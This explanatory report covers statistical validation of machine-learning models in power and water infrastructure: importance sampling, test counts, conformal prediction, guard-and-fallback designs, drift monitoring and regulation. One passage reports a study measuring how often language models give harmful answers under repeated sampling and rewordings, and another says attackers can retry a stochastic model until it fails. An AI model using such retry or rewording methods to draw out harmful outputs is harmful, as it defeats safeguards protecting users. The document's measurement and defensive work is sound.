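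The tester instead draws half the tests from the normal profile and half from hot days only. This gives about 5,070 hot days and 51 failures. Hot days are now 37 times as common as in service, so each hot-day failure counts as 1/37 of a failure. The estimate is 51/37 divided by 10,000, or 1.4 in 10,000 again, but it is now based on 51 failures.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that such weighting gives the right answer on average and derives an upper limit that holds with a chosen confidence after a finite number of tests. The tester has to know the normal profile and have an oracle that recognises every failure. Drawing some tests from the normal profile also limits how much any one failure can count; in the transformer example, a failure on a mild day counts as two.

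Their limit is less useful when no test fails. With the half-and-half mixture, supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 172,000 tests, nearly six times as many as the simple formula requires. The method is better for measuring failures that testers can provoke than for reducing the number of tests needed when none fail.

Testers can also concentrate their tests in the wrong place. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the tests rarely reach part of the region where failures occur, the few failures found there get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. A tester who tested only hot days would miss the spike at 20.2 °C and report too low a failure probability.

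In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs. A twentyfold reduction would still leave about 17,000 of the 342,000 years. They also checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary runs per request. Nobody could do the same check for a failure that occurs once in a billion runs.

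Another option is to extrapolate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses a small test set to forecast how risk grows when a model is widely used. The method is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Like a reliability growth model, it assumes that the pattern in the test data continues beyond that data.

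### More inputs or more repeats?

A stochastic model can fail on an input in one run and pass in the next, so the tester has to decide how many inputs to try and how often to repeat each one. Angell and colleagues show that one run per input is not enough. They gave language models 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable word. When it chose words by random sampling and ran 10,000 times on each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

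But repeats can't make up for having too few inputs. Suppose the tester runs n inputs k times each and averages all the results. The failure probability differs from input to input, and the variance of these probabilities is the "between" variance. The results for a single input also vary from run to run, and the average size of this variation is the "within" variance. Averaging k repeats divides only the within part by k, and averaging over n inputs divides everything by n:

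variance of the estimate = (between + within/k) / n

For example, suppose a language model that summarises alarm logs omits an important alarm in half of its runs on 10% of logs, and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is 5%, the between-log variance is 0.0225 and the within-log variance is 0.025. A tester with time for 1,000 runs can divide them among logs in several ways.

| Logs | Repeats of each | Standard deviation of the estimate |
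|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 percentage points |

With 100 logs, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because repeats don't reduce the variance between logs. If the model is deterministic, the variance within each log is zero and repeats contribute nothing.

The error can be worse when failures are rare. Running 300 logs 100 times each gives 30,000 runs, slightly more than the 29,956 in the formula. If the model always fails on 0.5% of logs, there is a 22% chance that none of those logs are among the 300. The tester would then see 30,000 passes and conclude that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 50 times that.

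Repeats are still worthwhile if new inputs are expensive. The most efficient number of repeats per input is √[(within/between) × (cost of a new input/cost of a run)]. In the alarm example, this is about five repeats if preparing a log costs 20 times as much as running and checking it once.

Rewordings also count as new inputs. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is of little use for predicting the probability for others.

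### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the tests follow the operational profile. If a warmer climate raises the number of days above 35 °C from 5 to 20 a year, the forecaster that failed 1.4 times in 10,000 will fail 5.5 times in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed. For a system that responds to accidents, the profile may be largely guesswork from the start, because few of the accidents have ever happened.

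The tests must also be independent. A tester who replays three weeks of minute-by-minute records gets about 30,000 tests, but neighbouring minutes are almost identical. In the extreme case where every test on a given day has the same result, the tester has only 21 independent tests, which support a limit of about 13%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one failure may make the next more likely.

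Retraining breaks the assumption that the model stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues calculated that if a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessor is 99% sure that a new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because the assessor's strong prior belief applied to the old version.

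Errors in the oracle can be just as damaging. If it recognises a random half of failures, the tester needs twice as many tests. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Sometimes the correct answer never becomes known. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a vehicle brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake. If a network disconnects a transformer, nobody can observe whether the transformer would have overheated.

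The failure probability describes inputs that arrive by chance, so it does not apply when an attacker chooses them. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, an attacker who finds such an input can send it every time. With a stochastic model, the attacker can also repeat the same input until it causes a failure. An input that causes a failure in one run in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure in 10,000 attempts.

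### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches an error range to a model's output and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Suppose the utility tests its forecaster on 99 days that it did not use for training and ranks the errors by size. The 90th smallest error is 6 MW, so the program reports its next forecast as 78 MW plus or minus 6 MW. If the new day is drawn from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The true load therefore has at least a 90% chance of lying between 72 and 84 MW. This assumption about the new day is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling the days would not change the probabilities.

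The 90% is an average over all days and over all the sets of 99 days the utility might have chosen. With any one set, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. More seriously, the range could miss on every day above 35 °C and still achieve 90% overall, because those days make up only 1.4% of the year. The utility can calculate a separate range for hot days, but to guarantee 90% it needs at least nine hot days, or about two years of records.

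The same shortage of data limits the method when failures are rare. To guarantee a range that misses only once in 10,000 days, it needs at least 9,999 days of past errors, or about 27 years. With fewer, it can guarantee only an infinitely wide range.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee. The average error of the French additive load model more than tripled in the first month of lockdown, so a range based on its earlier errors would have been much too narrow. Some versions of the method widen the range after each miss, which can restore the average success rate over a long period but can't prevent the first misses.

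### Two statements by nuclear regulators

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US (CNSC, ONR and NRC) stated that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. They also argued that most AI systems are so complex that it is "impossible to gain any significant assurance" of their safety from testing alone. They published the paper as a discussion of principles, not as formal guidance.

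The first statement is too strong if taken literally. If a frozen neural network passes 29,956 independent tests drawn from a known profile, and a reliable oracle judges the results, its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the network works.

The statement is much closer to the truth for the systems that nuclear regulators worry about most. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system at the Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and that the one proposed for the UK's EPR reactor needed 10⁻⁹. Showing by testing that the systems met these targets would take about 30 million and 3 billion failure-free demands respectively, and each demand would have to realistically simulate a kind of accident that has hardly ever happened. But the same limit applies to conventional software, as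 the 1993 papers showed.

Engineers can review the design of conventional software and trace its code to its requirements, which gives them some basis for confidence before statistical testing begins. Zhao and colleagues note that most of these established methods cannot be used for machine learning, so confidence in it has to depend more on testing.

The regulators support their second statement by noting that the number of internal states multiplies as systems become more complex. This explains why nobody can test every case, but the sample-size formula has no term for internal states, so a network with 138 million weights needs no more tests than one with 275 weights. Whether testing alone gives significant assurance depends mainly on the required failure probability and on how well engineers know the operational profile.

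If a model suggests which pumps to inspect, missing one fault in 100 may be tolerable, and 299 representative cases without a miss are substantial evidence that the model is good enough for that use. The regulators' conclusion holds for a reactor protection system, because the tests would have to rely on a simulator whose accuracy they can't establish. The regulators suggest that confidence in such a system may have to come from the components around the AI.

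## How can an incompletely validated model be used safely?

Tests might show that a model gives an unsafe answer no more than once in 1,000 uses. That is far too often for equipment that can injure people or black out a town. A utility can still use the model if no wrong answer can do serious harm by itself. Its engineers then have to validate the parts of the system that prevent harm, which are usually much simpler than the model.

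The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI component's inputs and outputs.

### Limiting what the model can do

In advisory use, the model makes recommendations and a person decides whether to follow them. The model needs to read plant data but not to send commands back. CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no standing connection into the plant's network. With this design, an attacker who takes over the model can't use it to operate a switch.

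An AI system that only gives advice can still cause harm. The nuclear regulators describe a system that analyses a power station's turbine records and identifies maintenance work to drop. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor shuts down more often too, which puts unnecessary demands on its safety systems. This harm might appear only months later.

The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. If a failure would be serious and people have time to verify each output before acting on it, the operator needs a robust verification process. If there isn't enough time, either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to limit the damage.

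A fixed limit on outputs is the simplest such component. Suppose a model sets the chlorine dose at a water works, and every dose from 0.5 to 2 mg per litre is safe. If the dosing controller rejects anything outside that range, the model's mistakes affect only cost and taste. But if a storm makes the river dirtier and the water needs at least 1.5 mg per litre, the controller will still accept an unsafe dose of 0.5. When the safe range depends on conditions in this way, the system also needs a component that measures them.

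### A guard with a fallback

In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed the Simplex architecture, a design that can be applied to an incompletely validated model. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can trust, and a guard that switches from the complex controller to the simple one when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

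Sorting a list of numbers shows how an unverified program can be used safely. A fast, unverified program sorts the list. A checker then confirms that each number is at least as large as the one before it and that the list still contains the same numbers. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, a slow program with a mathematical proof of correctness sorts the original list. The result is correct however bad the fast program is, so nobody has to validate the fast program. The slow program also sets a minimum speed, which engineers can raise by proving a faster one correct.

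A computer can discard a badly sorted list, but a plant can't undo an overflow. The guard therefore has to switch while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a model controls the flow into a water tank, whose level can rise by up to 4 cm a minute. The guard checks the level once a minute, the fallback closes the inlet valve, and the valve takes five minutes to shut. The sensor may be wrong by 2 cm. The guard has to switch when the remaining space is no less than

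fastest rise × (time between checks + time to shut the valve) + sensor error = 4 × (1 + 5) + 2 = 26 cm

Engineers can measure all of these numbers without knowing anything about the model, but the numbers apply to one particular plant. If the utility installs a bigger pump that fills the tank at 6 cm a minute, the margin has to grow to 38 cm, and a guard with the old setting may act too late.

The design also needs a safe state to fall back to. A utility can shut a valve or disconnect a transformer, but an aircraft can't simply shut down in flight. The nuclear regulators accept that conventional technology can't always intervene in time, and that failure may have such serious consequences that using AI would be very hard to justify.

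### One unsafe recommendation, step by step

Suppose a neighbouring substation is under repair. Some of its customers, who together use 20 MW, can get their power through the town's transformer, which can carry 110 MW, or from a hired diesel generator. A neural network forecasts the town's load and recommends how much of the 20 MW to transfer to the transformer. Every megawatt transferred saves fuel.

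The day is hot and overcast, at 35 °C with no solar output, and the previous day's load was 70 MW. The transformer formula from the first section correctly predicts the town's load as 20 + 42 + 35 = 97 MW. The network forecasts only 86 MW because it learned from records in which hot days were sunny.

1. The network adds 20 MW to its forecast, gets 106 MW and recommends transferring the full amount. It has no connection to the switches, so the recommendation goes to a guard.
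2. A fixed limit allows any transfer from 0 to 25 MW. The recommendation passes, because 20 MW is harmless on most days.
3. The guard makes its own estimate with the linear formula and always assumes that there is no sun. It adds a margin of 8 MW for the formula's errors. The total is 97 + 8 + 20 = 125 MW, so it rejects the transfer.
4. The fallback is to transfer nothing and run the generator. This plan is the same every time, and the formula never forecasts more than 108 MW for the town alone.
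5. The operator's screen shows the rejected recommendation and the reason for it. The operator starts the generator, and the program logs the case for the engineers who maintain the network.

If the guard had accepted the transfer, the load would have reached 117 MW. The last defence is a protection relay, which measures the transformer's current directly and disconnects the transformer if the overload lasts too long. A separate shutdown system like this should work regardless of what the network, the guard and the operator have done. But the relay protects the transformer by cutting power to the whole town, whereas the guard's intervention uses only some diesel.

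The guard in this example has a serious weakness because it uses the same thermometer as the network. If that thermometer sticks at 0 °C, the formula's estimate falls from 97 MW to 55 MW. The guard's total is then 55 + 8 + 20 = 83 MW, so it accepts the transfer.

### How often the model and the guard fail together

Suppose the model produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those outputs. If the failures are independent, the probability that an unsafe output gets through on any given demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

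Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe cases have a cause, such as the stuck thermometer, that also disables the guard. The guard works as before in the other 95%. The probability becomes

0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000051

This is about 51 times as high. The table shows what different improvements achieve if the model handles 100 demands a day.

| Unsafe cases that also disable the guard | Guard's miss rate in the other cases | Unsafe outputs that get through, per demand | Average time between them |
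|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 27 years |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 196 days |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 days |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 years |

Making the guard ten times as good adds only a few days, while removing four-fifths of the shared causes adds almost two years. The utility should therefore buy a second thermometer before it refines the guard's formula.

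Besides sharing sensors, the model and the guard may run on the same computer, receive the same delayed data or come from the same mistaken specification, any of which could cause both to fail. At NATS, the shared cause was identical software in the main and backup systems. A guard that is a neural network may have learned from the same incomplete records as the model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that one AI system installed at several reactor sites could fail at all of them for the same reason.

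The model and the guard can also fail together when they share nothing, because some days are hard for any method. Suppose 1% of demands come on extreme days, when the model and the guard each fail 5% of the time. On other days, each fails about once in 2,000 demands. Overall, each fails about once in 1,000 demands, but they fail together about 25 times in a million demands, even if their failures are independent on any given day.

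Engineers can test the guard by itself in an afternoon by giving it 2,995 invented unsafe recommendations. If it rejects them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 cases of that kind. But the invented cases contain only the causes that someone thought of. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% of the model's real unsafe outputs get past the guard, engineers need to see it reject 59 of them without missing any. If the model produces one unsafe output per 1,000 demands, that takes about 59,000 demands, or more than a year and a half of operation. Engineers can sooner find some causes of failure shared by the model and the guard by disconnecting or falsifying each sensor in turn and checking whether the guard still works.

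An independent relay that fails once in 100 demands would reduce the rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, although a shared cause could disable the relay too. The nuclear regulators recommend diversity, redundancy and separation so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A guard that checks requests one at a time can approve a series of actions that is harmful as a whole. Suppose the transformer's guard allowed any single transfer of up to 8 MW. It would then approve three 8 MW transfers in a row, which would put 24 MW on the transformer. Checking the total load after each transfer solves this problem.

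Some kinds of harm depend on the timing or order of actions as well as the current total. A pump motor may tolerate about four starts an hour before it overheats. A model following an electricity price that changes every five minutes could start it six times an hour, although no single start is wrong. The guard then needs a timer that enforces at least 15 minutes between starts. An agent could also cause harm by earthing a power line before disconnecting it. Electrical interlocks prevent this by blocking the earthing switch until the line is dead.

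Each timer or counter gives the guard some memory, which multiplies the number of sequences testers have to try. A guard with enough rules to cover every harmful sequence may become as hard to validate as the model. It's often easier to limit the physical quantity that causes the damage, such as the motor's temperature, than to list every sequence of actions that could lead to damage.

Guards that work correctly on their own can also conflict. If two towns each have a model and a guard, both may shift load to the same transmission line at the same time. Each guard checks only its own transformer, so someone has to assign the line's limit to a third guard or divide the line's capacity between the towns in advance.

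### People as a safeguard

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They also advise caution with AI that acts directly on a process, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

A person can help only if the process is slow enough for them to act in time. Suppose an operator takes two minutes to notice that the water tank is filling too fast, five to work out why and one to press the button, and the valve then takes five minutes to shut. The water can rise 52 cm in those 13 minutes, so with the 2 cm sensor error, the alarm has to sound at least 54 cm below the brim. If the water is normally higher than that, an operator can't be the main protection. In an electrical fault, equipment can fail within seconds, so only automatic protection is fast enough.

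People also get used to alarms. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, or one every ten days. If a warning light detects 99% of unsafe recommendations and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, it lights up about 21 times in ten days, and only one of those warnings is real. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real ones. They also warn that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further errors.

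The nuclear regulators point out that operators may trust a reliable model so completely that they stop checking its output and no longer provide an effective backup. Or they may be reluctant to follow it at all. Reactor operators are used to instruments whose logic they can memorise and whose faults are usually obvious, and a neural network has neither property.

An operator has little basis for rejecting the recommendation "transfer 20 MW" without also seeing the forecast, the guard's estimate and the current meter reading to compare. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to verify AI outputs against other sources, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They also warn that people lose manual skills when they rely on AI, which matters most when the fallback is manual control. There may also be too few skilled staff, as there were when NATS had to enter flight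 plans by hand.

### Needless fallbacks

A cautious guard will reject some safe outputs. If it rejects 1% of them, the transformer's operators start the generator unnecessarily about once a day, compared with one justified start every ten days. After a few weeks, someone will want to widen the guard's limits or switch it off.

Fallbacks carry their own risks. If 1% of demands trigger a needless fallback and one fallback in 10,000 causes a serious accident, needless fallbacks add one accident per million demands (0.01 × 0.0001). That equals the total risk expected to remain with the guard in place if its failures were independent of the model's. Shutting down a reactor or disconnecting a town is much more disruptive than starting a generator, so engineers usually try the least disruptive intervention first and use the shutdown system only if that fails.

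Engineers can reduce needless fallbacks by giving the guard a better estimate. In the transformer example, the guard always calculates its estimate as if there were no sun, which makes the estimate up to 12 MW too high. A validated solar meter would remove most of that error, but the guard would then depend on one more sensor. Reducing the 8 MW margin would also help, but the guard would miss more cases.

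The system may also switch back and forth every few minutes if the guard returns control to the model as soon as the model's output looks acceptable. Engineers can require a waiting period, or set a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away, just as the cooling fan starts above 80 °C but stops only below 70 °C. The nuclear regulators want designers to decide in advance when and how an AI system regains control after a person has taken over.

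### Trials without control

Before letting a model influence operations, the utility can run it on live data and only record its recommendations. Engineers often call this shadow mode. It exposes the model to the plant's real sensor faults and mix of conditions, which simulations tend to miss. At 100 recommendations a day, a month produces 3,000. If none is unsafe and the cases are independent, that is roughly enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. However, recommendations from the same hot afternoon are not independent, and a month of testing in spring does not show how the model performs in summer heat.

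When the model and the operator disagree during such a trial, engineers can observe only the result of the operator's choice, so they have to judge whether the model's choice would have been safe. The trial also can't reveal faults that appear only when the model's actions affect its next inputs, such as the growing swings of the pump model in the section on non-linearity.

CISA and its partners recommend that operators test a model first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and move it to the working plant only after enough tests elsewhere. A utility can continue this staged approach in the plant, for example by letting the model transfer at most 2 MW for the first summer and raising the limit as evidence accumulates.

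### Monitoring for drift

A model that was safe enough in its first year may not be safe enough in its second. Suppose the transformer forecast's errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 MW. An engineer can plot each day's error and investigate any that exceeds three standard deviations, or 9 MW. When the electric bus depot described in the first section opens, the first forecast will be about 12 MW too low, so its error will probably exceed this limit.

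From the second day, the forecasts are about 6 MW too low, but most of the errors stay within the daily limit. The engineer therefore also plots the weekly average error. If the daily errors are independent, the weekly average has a standard deviation of 3/√7, or 1.1 MW, and a limit of 3.4 MW, so the 6 MW error is detected in the first full week. A shift of 2 MW would usually stay within the weekly limit but exceed the 1.6 MW limit for a 30-day average. Smaller shifts take longer to detect, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

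The guard's linear formula also omits the depot, and an underestimate of 12 MW exceeds the 8 MW margin. A change in the town can therefore weaken both the model and the guard at once, even though neither has a fault. The utility has to monitor the guard's estimates as carefully as the model's.

For rare events, the utility may find out too late, or never, whether the model was right. It can instead count how often the guard rejects the model's output. If the guard rejects an average of one output a day, five or more rejections in a day would occur by chance only about once in 270 days. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds in advance at which the plant returns to its non-AI system.

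The guidance also tells operators to keep updating models with new plant data. This can correct drift, as it did for the French load forecasts in 2020, but each update produces a model that the earlier tests did not cover. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining can introduce new biases or make a model fit its latest data too closely. An updated model should therefore go through another trial, without control of the plant, before it replaces the old one.

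### A deployed system with measured results

Power-grid operators have been cautious with AI. Six of them, from Australia, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland, California and Texas, shared their experiences in September 2024, and ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that most were exploring AI and machine-learning techniques. PJM (2024), a US grid operator, concluded from its own trials that the technology has enormous potential but will take time to achieve it.

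An older example is the AI system that cools Google's data centres, which Google and its subsidiary DeepMind described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The companies began in 2016 with a neural network that only recommended actions, which staff carried out by hand. They later gave its successor direct control of the cooling equipment.

Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use and chooses one. It discards actions whose effects it can't predict with enough confidence. The software then checks the chosen action against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checks it again against its own limits. Staff can end AI control at any time, after which ordinary fixed rules take over.

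Google confined the system to a narrow operating range and accepted that this would limit the savings. It reported that savings in cooling energy grew from 12% to about 30% within nine months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar approach saved about 9% and 13% in later live experiments at two commercial buildings.

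The developers reported these figures themselves, and the figures measure energy, not safety. To calculate a combined failure rate, an outsider would need to know how often the system chose an unsafe action and how often the local controls failed to catch one. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in cooling, because temperatures change over minutes and the fixed rules had run the same equipment for years. The results show that a neural network can remain useful inside tight limits, but they provide little evidence about faster or more dangerous processes.

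### Official positions and their legal force

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also ask for a way to bypass or replace any AI system, and for plans that cover the new kinds of failure AI brings. They advise buyers to make vendors disclose the AI in their products and let the operator turn it off. The guidance is voluntary and does not override any existing law.

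The three nuclear regulators' paper has even less formal weight, since they state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. A plant operator still has to convince its national regulator under existing rules, and one regulator's approval does not bind the others. The paper does indicate that the regulators are likely to expect an AI failure to be either tolerable or contained by a more robust system.

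In the United States, the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are legally binding. They require transmission operators to keep the grid reliable by acting themselves or instructing others to act, and the staff who do this in real time must hold NERC certificates. The standards allow some automatic action, such as relays that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls too low, but a utility that follows a model's bad advice remains responsible for the result. ERCOT has considered using a language model to recommend cutting off a district in an emergency, but the operator on duty would still have to decide whether to do it.

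IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels, is not legally binding by itself, but regulators and contracts often refer to it. Two of its rules affect a guard for an AI model. Engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it as a safety system. They must also treat a safety function as frequently used if it has to act more than once a year. If a model made an unsafe recommendation every ten days, its guard would have to act about 36 times a year, so the guard would have to meet the standard's limits on dangerous failures per hour.

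IEC 61508 was not written for machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) discusses how the two can be used together. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, as in the transformer example. It notes that mature safety standards do not yet address AI and that some forbid it.

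TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. ISO and IEC are preparing TS 22440, a specification with the same title, whose first part will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, that part will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and engineers will have to use it alongside existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

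The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, classes AI as high-risk when it is intended to be a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation come mainly under their own safety laws. A neural network whose failure could endanger people or property might count as high-risk, but a load forecaster that only helps a utility buy electricity probably would not.

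The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The systems must also cope as well as possible with errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. People must be able to oversee and override them. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so a supplier has to justify what is appropriate for each use. Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

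These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For critical infrastructure, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

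## When is a simpler model the safer choice?

A utility that can't fully validate a neural network can add safeguards or use a simpler model. The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC cite a principle from engineering standards that a technology should suit its task and be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it might fail and few kinds of failure remain unknown. They warn that AI could needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

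Under this principle, a simpler model must still be useful. A forecast of 74 MW every day is simpler than the transformer formula, but it is useless. The regulators also accept that AI can be worth its risks. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. The risk of an AI system damaging the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the system spares the workers.

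The argument for a simpler model depends on three claims: engineers can check it more fully, fuller checks find more of the dangerous faults, and the lost accuracy does less harm than those faults would have done. Each claim is often but not always true.

### What fuller checks find

The transformer formula has only four numbers, and an engineer can judge whether each is sensible. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger linear model, with about 930,000 weights. It forecasts the next 96 hours of load in the German state of Baden-Württemberg from the past 720 hours of load, weather and calendar data, plus the weather and calendar data for the hours ahead. A tester could still calculate the model's highest and lowest outputs exactly, but nobody could judge that many weights one by one.

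Checking a program more fully also can't reveal how the world will change. The French load model was readable, but no check of it in 2019 would have predicted the errors it made during the 2020 lockdown. A check helps only if someone carries it out, as the missing logic for duplicate waypoints at NATS showed.

A readable model exposes some faults that tests on past data miss. The formula 20 + 0.9T + 0.5P fitted the records, in which hot days were always sunny, but an engineer who reads it can see that it ignores the solar panels. A network trained on the same records could make the same mistake and pass every test on held-back days, and an engineer could not find the mistake by reading its weights.

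Rudin (2019) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that important decisions call for models people can understand directly. ERCOT describes the alternative, explainable AI. One such technique, LIME, fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs around a single prediction, so its explanation may hold only near that prediction. For the network with the hidden spike, a line fitted between 18 and 20 °C would match the transformer formula perfectly but would not reveal the 30 MW error at 20.2 °C.

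Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. In her view, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well when the inputs are well-organised data with a clear meaning. Load forecasting uses data of this kind, and researchers have compared many models for this task.

### How much accuracy a simple forecaster gives up

The influential paper *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2023) found that on nine data sets, including one of electricity use, one-layer linear models forecast more accurately than several Transformers designed for the task. Transformers are the type of neural network behind language models.

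Newer models have outperformed those linear models. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared one of them, DLinear, with neural networks trained only on the load data and with models pretrained on many other kinds of time series. Each model forecast the next day's hourly load from past data. The table gives the average percentage error over a year for some of the models.

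| Model | New England | A North American utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear (linear) | 4.34% | 4.18% | 3.76% |
| Informer (Transformer) | 4.36% | 3.64% | 3.87% |
| PatchTST (Transformer) | 4.20% | 4.21% | 3.44% |
| TimesNet (another neural network) | 4.02% | 3.14% | 3.08% |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 3.44% | 2.86% | 2.72% |
| Chronos-2, trained further on the load data | 3.23% | 2.69% | 2.55% |

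DLinear was still competitive with the two Transformers trained from scratch, but the best version of Chronos-2 had errors 26% to 36% lower. Larger pretrained models were not always more accurate, as Moirai 2.0, with 11.4 million weights, beat one with 200 million on all three data sets.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear models, because DLinear handles each series separately and so can't use temperature to forecast load, as the transformer formula does. Hertel and colleagues gave their linear model weather data and tested it on three data sets, covering the whole of Baden-Württemberg, 200 local feeders and 287 customers in Portugal. The best Transformer's error was 6.6% to 10.7% lower than that of the next best type of model, which was a neural network on all three data sets. A utility that chose the linear model would therefore have given up at least that much accuracy.

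Added complexity did not always help. Hertel and colleagues also built a Transformer with optional extra components, but the standard design was more accurate on all three data sets.

More accurate models can also be more sensitive to bad inputs. When Kaljevic and colleagues supplied the next day's true weather and other inputs in advance, the best Chronos-2 error for New England fell to 1.67%. They then added random errors to these inputs. The Chronos-2 error rose to 7.29% at the highest setting, where the added errors were five times the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of the same inputs. At that setting, every model that used the corrupted inputs, both in New England and at the utility, did worse than DLinear had done without them. Errors that large are more typical of a faulty data feed than of an ordinary weather forecast, but a utility has to plan for both.

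Average errors can hide failures on particular days. In Baden-Württemberg, Chronos-2 made large errors around public holidays. It forecast too much load before Christmas 2024, for example, and missed the long weekend after Ascension Day. Adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays reduced its average error, but neural networks trained on the state's own data were still more accurate.

Both studies compare models by their average errors, not by their errors at peak load. Suppose a new forecaster is wrong by 20 MW on the five days a year above 35 °C and by 3 MW on other days. The old one is wrong by 8 MW on the hot days and by 4 MW on other days. The new forecaster has the lower average error, 3.2 MW against 4.1 MW, but is much worse on the hot days, when the transformer is closest to its limit.

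### Comparing the costs

Suppose a neural network's average error is 1 MW lower than the formula's, and each megawatt of error costs the utility £200 a day in reserve power, so the network saves £73,000 a year. If a dangerous fault would cause £5 million of damage, the network is worth using only if it adds fewer than 0.0146 such faults a year, or one in 68 years. By the sample-size formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 205 years without a dangerous fault. The utility can't measure the added fault rate well enough to know whether the network is worth using, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler formula.

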